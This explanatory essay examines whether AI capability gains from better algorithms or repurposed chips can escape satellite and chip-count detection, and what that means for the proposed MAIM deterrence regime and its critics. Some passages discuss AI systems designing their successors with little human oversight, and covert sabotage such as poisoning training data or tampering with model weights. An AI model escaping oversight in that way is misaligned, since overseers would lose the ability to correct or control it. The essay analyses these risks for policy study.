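# AI capability gains that leave no visible compute signature

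## Computing power in AI and the traces it leaves

Developers can make artificial intelligence systems more capable by using more computing power or by finding methods that get better results from the computing power they already have. More computing power generally means more chips, and large numbers of chips need buildings, electricity and cooling that outsiders can see. Better methods don't require any of these, so a developer may make large gains while satellite photographs of its data centres show no change.

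Governments care whether AI capability gains leave visible traces of computing power because they want to know how far their rivals have come. This matters most for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's destabilizing AI project, because a state can't credibly threaten a project it hasn't noticed. How much a state can notice depends on what developers do with their computing power and how much of that is visible from outside.

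### What compute is and where it goes

*Compute* means the computation that goes into developing or running AI, and also the chips that supply it. Computation is counted in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a site's chips can do per second by 1.979×10¹⁵, the peak for one H100. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the chips at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, can do about 1.60×10²⁰ such operations per second, or about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

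AI developers use their chips for four kinds of work. Pre-training is the first large training run, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Post-training is all later training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Researchers also run experiments to decide which methods to use in a large run. Inference is running the finished model to answer users.

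*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' research budgets went to the final runs that produced released models. The share was 9.6% of about $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024. It was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclose their budgets in stock-market filings. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data and models that were never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the actual FLOP may well be smaller than their share of spending.

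Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development and half to inference (serving users). If final training runs took the same share of research and development compute as in 2024, the runs behind OpenAI's released models used roughly a twentieth of its total compute. Someone who had counted all of OpenAI's chips would therefore know the maximum size of its next training run but little about its actual size.

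### What outsiders can see

An AI project's *compute signature* is the set of outwardly visible signs of its computing. The first signs come from chip sales. Epoch AI uses financial reports and analysts' estimates to count the world's AI chips and work out who holds them. It found that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports from the same data that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

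Once construction begins, Epoch AI's analysts look in satellite pictures for cooling units with fans on or around a building, rows of backup generators along its side, and an electrical substation close by. Warehouses and factories seldom have all three. Because diesel generators pollute, a data centre normally also needs an air-quality permit, a public document that shows how many generators the owner plans and how large they are.

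Horinger is a good example because such paperwork is harder to get in China. Epoch AI used satellite images to follow the site from the start of land clearing in October 2023. Its analysts judged the first building operational in June 2025, when coloured streaks on some of the cooling fans showed that the blades were turning. By August 2026, three buildings were running, with an estimated 170 megawatts (MW) of power for computing hardware.

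Analysts estimate a data center's power use from its cooling equipment. They count the units, measure the fans, look up how much heat equipment of that size can remove, and work out how much electricity must be turning into heat inside. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports a cooling estimate of 286 MW for four buildings at Horinger, where the substation can carry 304 MW and the backup generators can supply 230 MW. The estimate agrees fairly well with those figures for a measurement made from space. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. It made at least one large error when it first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, an implausible figure for a building of that size.

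The largest AI data centres are conspicuous. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, the Tennessee data centre of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, had a capacity of about 946 MW, more than any other AI data centre. The November update of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put an Amazon site in New Carlisle, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, ahead of it at about 1,037 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data centre figures are estimates of capacity, and a site may not always run at full capacity. An error of up to a factor of 1.4 either way means the true figure for Colossus 2 in September could lie anywhere from about 680 to 1,320 MW.

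Power is also an imperfect guide to compute. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at 946 MW, or nearly 1,200 per megawatt. Horinger, which uses Huawei chips, has fewer than 500 per megawatt. Someone who knows a site's electricity supply but not its chips could misjudge its computing power by a factor of two and a half.

It is much harder to see what the chips are doing. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst concluded that ordinary satellite pictures are good for tracking construction but poor for tracking a running site, because so little changes outside. Pictures can still reveal discrepancies. Musk's company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at the older Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs in spring 2025 showed 35. After residents complained,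 the company began to remove the extra ones. The analyst thought that thermal satellites, which record heat from roofs, chillers and substations, might reveal more about operating sites, but left that to future work.

It can even be unclear who is using a data center, because AI developers rent much of their compute and, according to Epoch AI, the arrangement for a given building is often secret. Epoch AI's database of sites covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute in December 2026, with a range from 30% to 79%. The database concentrates on large sites, so most of the rest is missing because staff have not looked for it yet, though some is in places that are hard to find.

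### How small a data centre can outsiders find?

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that, if nobody is actively hiding it, a data centre stays mostly detectable down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW. At that size the cooling plant is unusually large for the building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the rooftop equipment looks like that of many commercial buildings. At 100 the whole facility fits into a 12-metre container and has no distinguishing signs.

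Electricity records also become less useful for finding smaller data centres. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough that investigators could conceivably check them one by one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of other commercial customers have similar loads.

The 10,000 figure is acknowledged to be uncertain. It rests on one open analysis, using an automated classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. The classifier found every facility above 10 MW and missed those below, but the sample included only four of these, drawing between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Intelligence agencies may well do better. But Epoch AI points out that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious outside fans and can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Deliberate concealment makes detection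 harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Because the visible sign of a data center is its heat, the detection threshold is a level of power, and the amount of computing that fits under it depends on the chips. Ten megawatts supports fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger's efficiency and nearly 12,000 at that of Colossus 2. As chips improve, a building can hold more computing without becoming easier to detect.

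### Effective compute

Better algorithms have a similar effect, and a term exists for it. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

effective compute = physical FLOP × efficiency relative to a reference method

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, performs about 3×10²⁶ FLOP in a 90-day training run. If the developer finds a training method six times as efficient, the same run achieves what would have taken about 1.9×10²⁷ FLOP with the old method. The chips, the building and the power supply of roughly 100 MW stay the same.

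The number of useful FLOP is uncertain because chips never reach their peak speed in practice. For a chip of the H100 class, that peak is 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training. The example uses about 40% of the peak. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, an export version of the H100 with slower connections, and less for reinforcement learning. With their pre-training range, the same cluster would perform between 1.2 and 2.7×10²⁶ FLOP. So even an observer with a perfect chip count would know the physical FLOP only to within a factor of about two, before accounting for differences in algorithms.

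One can also read the sixfold gain the other way round. To match its old result, the developer now needs only about 5×10²⁵ FLOP, which the full cluster finishes in 15 days, or about 17,000 of its chips finish in 90. A tenfold gain would bring the job down to 10,000 chips, right at the edge of what Koopmanschap and Barten think observers can reliably find. (The multiplier strictly describes the cost of reaching a result that the old method could also reach. Whether a sixfold saving buys everything that a run six times larger would have bought is a separate, empirical matter.)

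How much that edge matters depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs, and experts disagree widely about this. Four of the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would prohibit training runs above a fixed size, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At the rate in the example, a barely detectable cluster of 10,000 chips would pass the lowest limit in three days but need almost eight years to reach the highest.

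### What "no signature" can mean

"AI progress without a compute signature" can refer to any of three situations, and what an observer can detect differs in each.

A capability gain can leave no visible compute signature when the developer buys no new hardware. For example, a developer may adopt a better training method and run it on the same cluster for the same kind of work. A rival may know the site well, down to the number of fans on the roof, and have a fair estimate of the chips inside. But it doesn't know how much more the new method gets from those chips, so it will underestimate the developer's capability even with the right chip count.

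A capability gain with no visible compute signature can also mean that the developer put installed hardware to another use. Developers have a lot of room to do this. If OpenAI had raised the share of its 2024 research spending that went to final training runs from 10% to 30%, it could have tripled the size of those runs without renting another chip. If it had moved half of the compute that served users in 2025 to research, its research compute would have grown by 50%. After the release of GPT-5, which broke OpenAI's pattern of scaling up training compute about a hundredfold with each generation, Epoch AI observed that training runs were growing more slowly than the infrastructure around them, which left developers more spare compute relative to the size of a run. There is even more room beyond the leading developers, since Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does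 not go to frontier AI. A developer can also use another company's hardware. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI built and owns, as a site that Anthropic uses. In all these cases construction did leave a signature, perhaps years earlier, so a rival can put a ceiling on what the site might do but can't tell when its use changes.

A capability gain can also leave no visible compute signature because the work is too small to notice. A facility of 1,000 H100-equivalents, at the rate in the example, performs about 3×10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, and from outside it looks like many other commercial buildings. The same job could also be a fraction of a percent of the work at a site the size of Colossus 2. If nobody has found the small facility, a rival has no building to watch or threaten. It can only use sales records to put an upper limit on the hidden computing power, and about a million chips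 in those records have no known owner.

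## The view that dangerous AI projects can be seen in time

A developer can hide a thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building, but the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction rests on the judgement that a decisive AI project would need far more, and that rival states would notice it while they could still stop it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the proposal with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). The paper discusses what states will do when a rival gets close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

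### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could overpower its rivals. It could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including some that cancel out a rival's nuclear arsenal. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that promises would not be enough, since an American assurance of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. States therefore have a strong reason to disable a rival's project before it succeeds, and each knows that its rivals do too. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat of sabotage already exists without any treaty, and they want governments to make it orderly enough to discourage the most dangerous projects without starting a war.

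The threatened responses form an *escalation ladder*, a series of increasingly severe steps. The first is espionage, which intelligence agencies use to learn what a rival is building and where it is vulnerable. The next is covert sabotage. Insiders could tamper with training data or with a model's weights (the numbers that a training run produces), and hackers could quietly degrade a run so that the finished model performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If covert methods fail, a state could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. After that it could bomb the data centre, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. In the worst case it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. They also want developers to build large data centres far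 from cities, so that an attack would harm fewer people.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side will start a nuclear war because the other would retaliate. Sabotage under MAIM comes before the feared event and is closer to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, a comparison Hendrycks and Khoja make. They point out that this removes some familiar problems of deterrence. A state doesn't need weapons that would survive a first strike, and a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back even if it would never learn who did it. But a state can't sabotage a project that has already succeeded, while it can still retaliate after an attack it failed to foresee. MAIM therefore depends more on early warning than nuclear retaliation does.

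### Intelligence recursion as the red line

Hendrycks and colleagues single out the *intelligence recursion* as the development to watch for. This is fully autonomous AI research in which many AI copies design the next generation. Today, AI systems assist human researchers. They ask the reader to imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. In theory, those copies would do as much work as a million researchers. Actual progress would speed up by much less, if only because experiments take time to run, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

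A recursion could turn a small lead into a very large one. Some critics doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, because their AI capabilities are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the gap before a recursion is weak evidence of the gap afterwards. If a developer starts six months ahead and then runs at ten times the normal pace for a year while its rival continues as before, it would finish about nine and a half years ahead, measured at the rival's pace. Hendrycks and Khoja also claim that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. They quote Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, on turning a temporary lead into a durable one, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, on doing a decade's research in a year or a month.

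Hendrycks and Khoja have two further reasons for treating a recursion as a *red line*, the rival's action that would trigger a threatened response. First, a recursion is a likely way to lose control, because humans would exercise little oversight while AI systems designed their successors. Second, a threat against one method of development leaves other methods open, which gives a rival a reason to choose a safer one. They reject a red line at "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as too empty to shape anyone's expectations. But they don't think a red line has to be exact, and note that American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response.

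The plan also needs a long enough *response window*, the time between detecting a rival's advance and that advance becoming decisive. David Abecassis, one of the critics, has argued that a recursion could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, going from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage.

Rivals can respond to a recursion only after they notice it, so they have less time than the recursion lasts. If a rival took three months to confirm a recursion running at ten times the normal pace, the developer would already have made two and a half years' worth of progress. The rival would still have 21 months to respond if the recursion lasted two years, but none if it lasted three months. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a recursion might be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red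 line, in which case they say states could use the same monitoring to enforce an earlier one.

### Why they expect to see a rival's project

The case for early warning begins with compute, which Hendrycks and colleagues call the most robust tracker of AI capability. They cite a correlation of more than 95% between a model's training compute and its performance on standard benchmark tests. If that relationship holds, a state that wants to build the most capable AI needs an enormous number of chips, which its rivals can look for.

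Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could bring a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Replacing the site's chips later would be impractical, and saboteurs would have years to act during construction.

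These points mainly support the claim that a developer can't shield a data centre from attack, but they also bear on whether it can hide one. A buried gigawatt site would still need equipment to release about a gigawatt of heat above ground, and the digging would be hard to miss.

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect satellites to find undeclared data centres, though they say so in a passage about chip smuggling rather than in their account of MAIM. The evidence on detection supports this for the largest sites but is weaker for smaller ones that a developer deliberately hides. The argument is therefore strongest if a recursion needs a frontier-scale data centre.

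The forum essay *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence) restates the case and applies it to the United States. It advises against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, arguing that rivals would sabotage it. The essay's reasons are that the data centres would be easy to detect and target, and that many researchers at American laboratories have backgrounds and family in rival nations.

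### What the correlation with compute can support

The correlation carries a good deal of weight in this argument, and it comes from two studies of language models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, wanted to know whether tests of AI safety measure anything besides general capability. Hendrycks was one of the authors. For one part of the work they took 27 base models, which are models that have finished pre-training but have had no post-training, and combined each model's results on twelve benchmarks into a single capability score. They estimated the compute behind most of their models with a standard formula:

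training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Ren and colleagues ranked AI models by training FLOP and by capability, and found a rank correlation of 96.5%.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected 77 base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that a developer trains in much the same way at different sizes, such as the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Within a family, they found that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training FLOP:

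S ≈ θ × log(C) + ν

Here S is capability, C is training FLOP, and θ and ν describe how efficiently the family turns compute into capability. For each family with comparable data, the line accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the main capability measure, a correlation of about 0.95 or higher.

These results are strong, and they support part of Hendrycks and colleagues' argument. If one state has a hundred times as much compute as another, an observer can be fairly confident that it will train better models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the correlation when discussing how to keep AI chips from smugglers and rogue groups, and it is good evidence for doing so, because a group with very few chips is unlikely to catch up with the leaders by ingenuity alone.

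MAIM poses a harder problem, because a state also has to notice when a rival pulls ahead using chips that are already known about. In the formula, C stays the same, but S can rise if the developer finds a training method with a higher θ or ν. The sixfold gain in the earlier example would raise S by θ × log(6). A correlation with compute can't show how often this happens, since it only describes models whose compute differs.

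Ruan and colleagues report that efficiency varies widely between model families, so they don't use raw FLOP as a common scale. Instead, they estimate how many FLOP the Llama-2 family would have needed to match each model, a form of effective compute. When they tried to predict how well larger models would do at tasks such as arithmetic and unscrambling words, training FLOP gave much worse predictions than their capability measure. They think this is probably because FLOP aren't comparable across families.

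By a rough calculation, a 96.5% correlation could hide a sixfold difference in training efficiency. The base models that Ren and colleagues tested ranged from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters, a factor of 360. The calculation assumes that developers trained them all on the same amount of text, that the models were spread evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, and that capability followed the logarithm of effective compute. It also treats the rank correlation as an ordinary one. Under these assumptions, 96.5% is consistent with efficiency typically differing from the average by a factor of about 1.6, and with a gap of about six times between unusually good and unusually poor training methods. The true range of compute was probably wider, because developers tend to train larger models on more text, and a wider range would allow even larger gaps.

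The FLOP formula also counts only pre-training. A correlation among base models does not measure what developers gain from later reinforcement learning or from spending more computation on each answer.

### Spies and inspectors

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on espionage as well as compute. Espionage is the first step on their escalation ladder, and it has to supply most of the information that a chip count leaves out. A recursion would consist of experiments and many AI copies running at once, which from outside would probably look like a data centre's ordinary work. A rival could therefore know every large site and still not know whether a recursion had begun at one of them. To find out, it would need a source inside the company or access to its computers.

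Hendrycks and Khoja think it is quite feasible to detect dangerous AI projects in time. They describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, which leaves the laboratories' information open to any well-resourced state. They also doubt that a government needs much persuading to look, since intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology even when the stakes are low.

Espionage is a strong answer to the problem of unseen algorithms as long as security stays weak. A spy can steal a training method or report that a company has moved its chips to autonomous research, neither of which has a visible compute signature. Developers could improve their security, but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening a project against sabotage would take time and money away from research, and that a developer that did so while refusing demands for transparency would reveal its hostile intentions. The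 signal might be less clear than they suggest, because companies have ordinary reasons to keep thieves out. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from rogue actors, which calls for better security.

Critics have focused on what happens when observation fails. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that states could miss advances or mistake a rival's ordinary activity for a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could push states into early or mistaken attacks. But they say this danger comes from any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce it by encouraging states to communicate and to open their projects to checks. If they are right, MAIM may be better than an unregulated race even when observation is poor, but this does not show that a rival will see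 a dangerous project in time.

To address poor visibility, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest verifying where chips are and inspecting data centres with the help of AI. They expect these checks to supplement espionage eventually, but they don't think states will accept them without strong cause, which they believe the threat of sabotage provides. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss AI-assisted inspection, but only for "the far future", when AI development may need less compute. They thus accept that compute could become a poorer guide to what a rival is building, and their plan assumes this will happen slowly enough for inspectors to be in place first.

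## The view that the decisive advance could be software and go unseen

Jason Ross Arnold accepts most of the reasoning behind MAIM, including the premise that a state with sole control of superintelligence would dominate the others, but he objects that the others may not notice a rival approaching it. In his August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, he points out that the AI-assisted inspection tools Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind don't exist yet, and might still not exist when a rival passes the critical stage. Until they do, states would have to judge each other's progress from chips, buildings and espionage, and Arnold expects them to judge it badly.

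### Four ways to misjudge a rival

Arnold calls compute, chips and data centres the "big three" that MAIM relies on states to observe. He wants states to keep watching them but thinks they are poor predictors of progress by themselves. He adds a "second big three": new algorithms, new architectures (the basic designs of models), and ways of learning more from less data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers spent much less than American companies did on their leading models. The second big three all affect efficiency, which a chip count doesn't measure.

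Arnold also worries about speed, because progress may come in spurts, while spies, inspectors and saboteurs need time to do their work. Software can also spread through a company faster than hardware. At Horinger, 20 months passed between the start of land clearing and the first working building, whereas a company that finds a better training method can use it in its next run.

Rivals also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some spread over several sites. Rivals would have fewer places to watch if a decisive project needed a frontier-scale cluster, since five companies own most of the world's AI chips. He thinks spying is easier for China than for the United States, because American laboratories have weak security while Chinese companies work closely with a government that faces fewer limits in catching spies. But many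 Chinese companies publish their models, which lets outsiders study them.

Finally, espionage can raise tensions. To judge how good a secret training method is, a spy needs much of the information that a thief would need to copy it, so the target can't easily tell monitoring from theft. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false information that understates its progress, which is easier to do for an algorithm than for a data center with visible cooling units.

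### Missed signs and false alarms

Arnold describes two kinds of error that could follow. In a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is racing ahead, and sabotages what was really a national cloud-computing programme. China then retaliates. In a false negative, American agencies miss a powerful new model architecture, and China gets superintelligence first.

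A state can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Suppose it believes there is a probability p that a rival has begun a bid for superintelligence. Let M be what it would lose by leaving a real bid alone instead of attacking it, and F what it would lose by attacking a harmless project. If it only wants to minimize its expected loss, it attacks when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

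If missing a real bid and attacking by mistake are equally bad, the state attacks when it thinks a bid is more likely than not. If missing a real bid is a hundred times worse, it attacks once it puts the probability of a bid above about 1%. MAIM assumes that a missed bid could be fatal, so M, the loss from missing one, is very large.

Hidden software progress can lead such a state to attack even when it sees no warning sign, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the state initially believes there is a 5% chance of a bid, and watches for a sign that appears in 10% of ordinary projects. If the sign also appears in 95% of real bids, seeing it raises the probability to 33%, and the state attacks. Not seeing it lowers the probability to 0.3%, and the state waits. Now suppose real bids depend more on software and the sign appears in only half of them. Seeing the sign raises the probability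 to 21%, but not seeing it only lowers the probability to 2.8%, which is still above the 1% threshold, so the state attacks in both cases.

Real governments are more cautious than this, if only because the rival might retaliate. Fear of retaliation raises F, and it lowers M by making attacks on real bids less worthwhile. Even so, hidden progress makes both of Arnold's errors more likely, because a state that knows it could miss a bid has less reason to be reassured when it sees no sign of one.

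### Seven conditions for deterrence

Four months before Arnold's essay, David Abecassis asked what any deterrent needs in order to work. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he gives seven conditions:

1. The rival can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
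4. It has a credible ability to carry out its threat.
5. It has a credible will to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis illustrates his framework with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The framework's first two conditions are easy to meet in that case, because an invasion would require a large attack that nobody would overlook, but they are much harder to meet for software.

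A red line that forbids training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would miss a developer with a training method six times as efficient, who could get the same result from about 1.7×10²⁶ FLOP. Hendrycks and Khoja avoid this problem by drawing their line at an activity, the intelligence recursion. But Abecassis thinks a developer could approach a recursion gradually, in what strategists call *salami slicing*. He expects AI's help to AI researchers to grow smoothly. A company could hand its systems one more task at a time, and no single step would look serious enough to justify an attack.

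He also thinks that a red line at recursion comes very late, because the gap between an acceptable use, such as autonomous software development, and a decisive one, such as a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal, could be extremely short. The line could be drawn earlier, at the capabilities that make recursion possible, but AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a model built to be the best at programming would probably also be better at AI research. A line broad enough to catch such a model would forbid much of the ordinary progress that Hendrycks and colleagues want to allow.

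Monitoring is difficult even for the developer. Abecassis notes that companies have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. Capabilities can also grow considerably after a model's main training, through post-training techniques and *scaffolding*, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. An inspector could competently test a model and find it safely below the red line, but the model could cross that line a few months later without another large training run. A foreign government that relies on espionage must also interpret what the developers themselves believe. Abecassis gives no figures for the gains after training, and his argument matters much less if they are usually small.

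Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular. If a state needs inspections to tell whether a rival has crossed the red line, it can't obtain those inspections with a threat that depends on the red line. He suggests that states could instead threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI. He says this appears to be unprecedented, and he expects states to resist it as blackmail.

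A state could instead make refusal of inspections its red line, because a refusal is easy to observe. That would break the circle and help the state miss fewer dangerous projects, but it would have to be willing to attack a project that might be harmless.

### Judging how close a rival is

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, raised the same difficulty in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, and Mazarr later restated their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Each side would study the other with near-paranoia, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

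An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point compares detecting such an advance with detecting the first Soviet atomic test. American and British weather aircraft carried paper filters that picked up radioactive particles in the days and weeks after the explosion. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that their country had lost its nuclear monopoly until they saw more evidence. According to the essay, there will probably be no similar way to detect the first superintelligence, and neither side is likely to know for certain when a rival's AI has begun to improve itself.

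Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, distinguish between failing to see a project and failing to understand it. A rival might miss a project if its developer spreads the computing over many sites or conceals the data centre. A rival could also watch a project and still misjudge what the AI can do in a conflict. Software progress makes this second failure more likely because it changes what a known site can produce. Wildeford and Delaney add that the United States could deliberately make its progress hard to assess, so that China wouldn't know when or where to strike. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without close coordination between the two sides.

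The critics disagree about how much harm a missed advance would do. Arnold fears a sudden breakthrough, while Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others. Mazarr also thinks many of its benefits will take years to become real power, because people have to validate discoveries and manufacture products. If he is right, a red line is hard to draw, but a rival who misses one better algorithm has probably not lost much.

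Delaney takes a middle position in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, his December 2025 review of whether the threat of Chinese sabotage would deter the United States from building superintelligence. He thinks China would probably notice an American bid in time if the decisive period lasted months to years. A large algorithmic breakthrough could catch China unawares, but he would find that surprising after several years of fairly steady progress. Steady progress in published models is only indirect evidence, since a developer could hold back a breakthrough.

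### The reply, and what it concedes

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give some independent support for this in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that if nations believe AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have an incentive to start a preventive war, especially when rivals can't credibly promise restraint. That incentive exists whether or not anyone has announced a policy of sabotage.

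Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an inexact red line can still deter, citing courts, which enforce laws that demand "reasonable" conduct without defining it exactly, and American warnings about cyberattacks. States could start with a vague line and clarify it through talks. If talks failed, an early, limited act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nothing would happen.

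These examples answer the objection that the line is vague, but not the objection that a state may not know when a rival has crossed it. A NATO country can see the jet on radar, and a government whose power grid has failed knows that something has happened. In both cases the uncertainty is about the response. With a hidden software advance, the state that is supposed to respond may not know that the advance has happened.

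The reply also changes what MAIM's defenders have to show. If poor visibility is a general danger, they can't assume it away, and they have to show that a threat that depends on observation reduces the danger rather than speeding up pre-emption.

There is a fair case that an escalation ladder reduces the danger. Without any agreed steps, a frightened state might go straight to missiles. The ladder gives it less drastic options to try first, and a covert cyberattack on a harmless training run is a much smaller mistake than bombing the building. In the terms used above, the ladder lowers F. The cost of protecting a project against sabotage would also slow a developer determined to race, leaving more time to respond.

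The argument that this view speeds up pre-emption starts with a spiral that Arnold describes. Each side reasons that if the other thinks it is close to superintelligence, the other will attack, so it should attack first. Smaller first steps may not stop this if decision-makers think only a decisive blow will work in time. Mazarr adds that a state that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked could then prevent the attack, which gives it a reason to hurry.

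The threat of sabotage also changes which methods are attractive. Delaney observes that if Washington expected sabotage and expected to back down, its best strategy might be to avoid racing visibly. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats against the riskiest methods will push developers towards safer ones, but developers could also respond by choosing methods that rivals can't see. Keeping an algorithm secret would not reveal hostile intentions in the way that an underground data centre might.

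How these effects balance depends mainly on how well states can see inside each other's projects. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM accepted that limited visibility makes it less stable than nuclear deterrence. The commenter didn't think this was a problem while laboratories had terrible security and there were few frontier data centres, but expected states would eventually have to deal with it. One of Delaney's suggestions for people who favour MAIM is that the United States should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can still see inside its projects.

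Some RAND researchers would give up the threat altogether. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Neither proposal requires a state to notice exactly when a rival crosses a line, although Mazarr still wants the best possible intelligence on China's progress.

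### Four questions of fact

The defenders and critics of MAIM could settle a good part of their disagreement by answering four questions:

1. How large are the gains that leave no visible compute signature? A state with a fifth of its rival's compute needs methods five times as efficient as the rival's to draw level in effective compute. It gains no ground if the rival finds the same methods. If hidden advantages are usually below a factor of two, they are hard to tell from the ordinary errors in estimating a site's useful FLOP, and chip counts remain a fair guide. If they reach a factor of ten, a cluster of 10,000 chips can do the work of 100,000.

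2. Do hidden gains produce frontier progress or only catch-up progress? MAIM is meant to prevent one state from getting far ahead. A developer that quietly reaches a level its rival already has makes the gap smaller, though it may alarm a rival that had counted on a longer lead. The worst case in Arnold's argument requires an unseen advance past everyone else.

3. Does finding better methods take visible compute? Most of OpenAI's research spending in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, including experiments. If good algorithms come only from large experiments, a state can at least list the companies that might find them, even if it can't tell when they do. If a small team with a thousand chips can find them, that list becomes very long.

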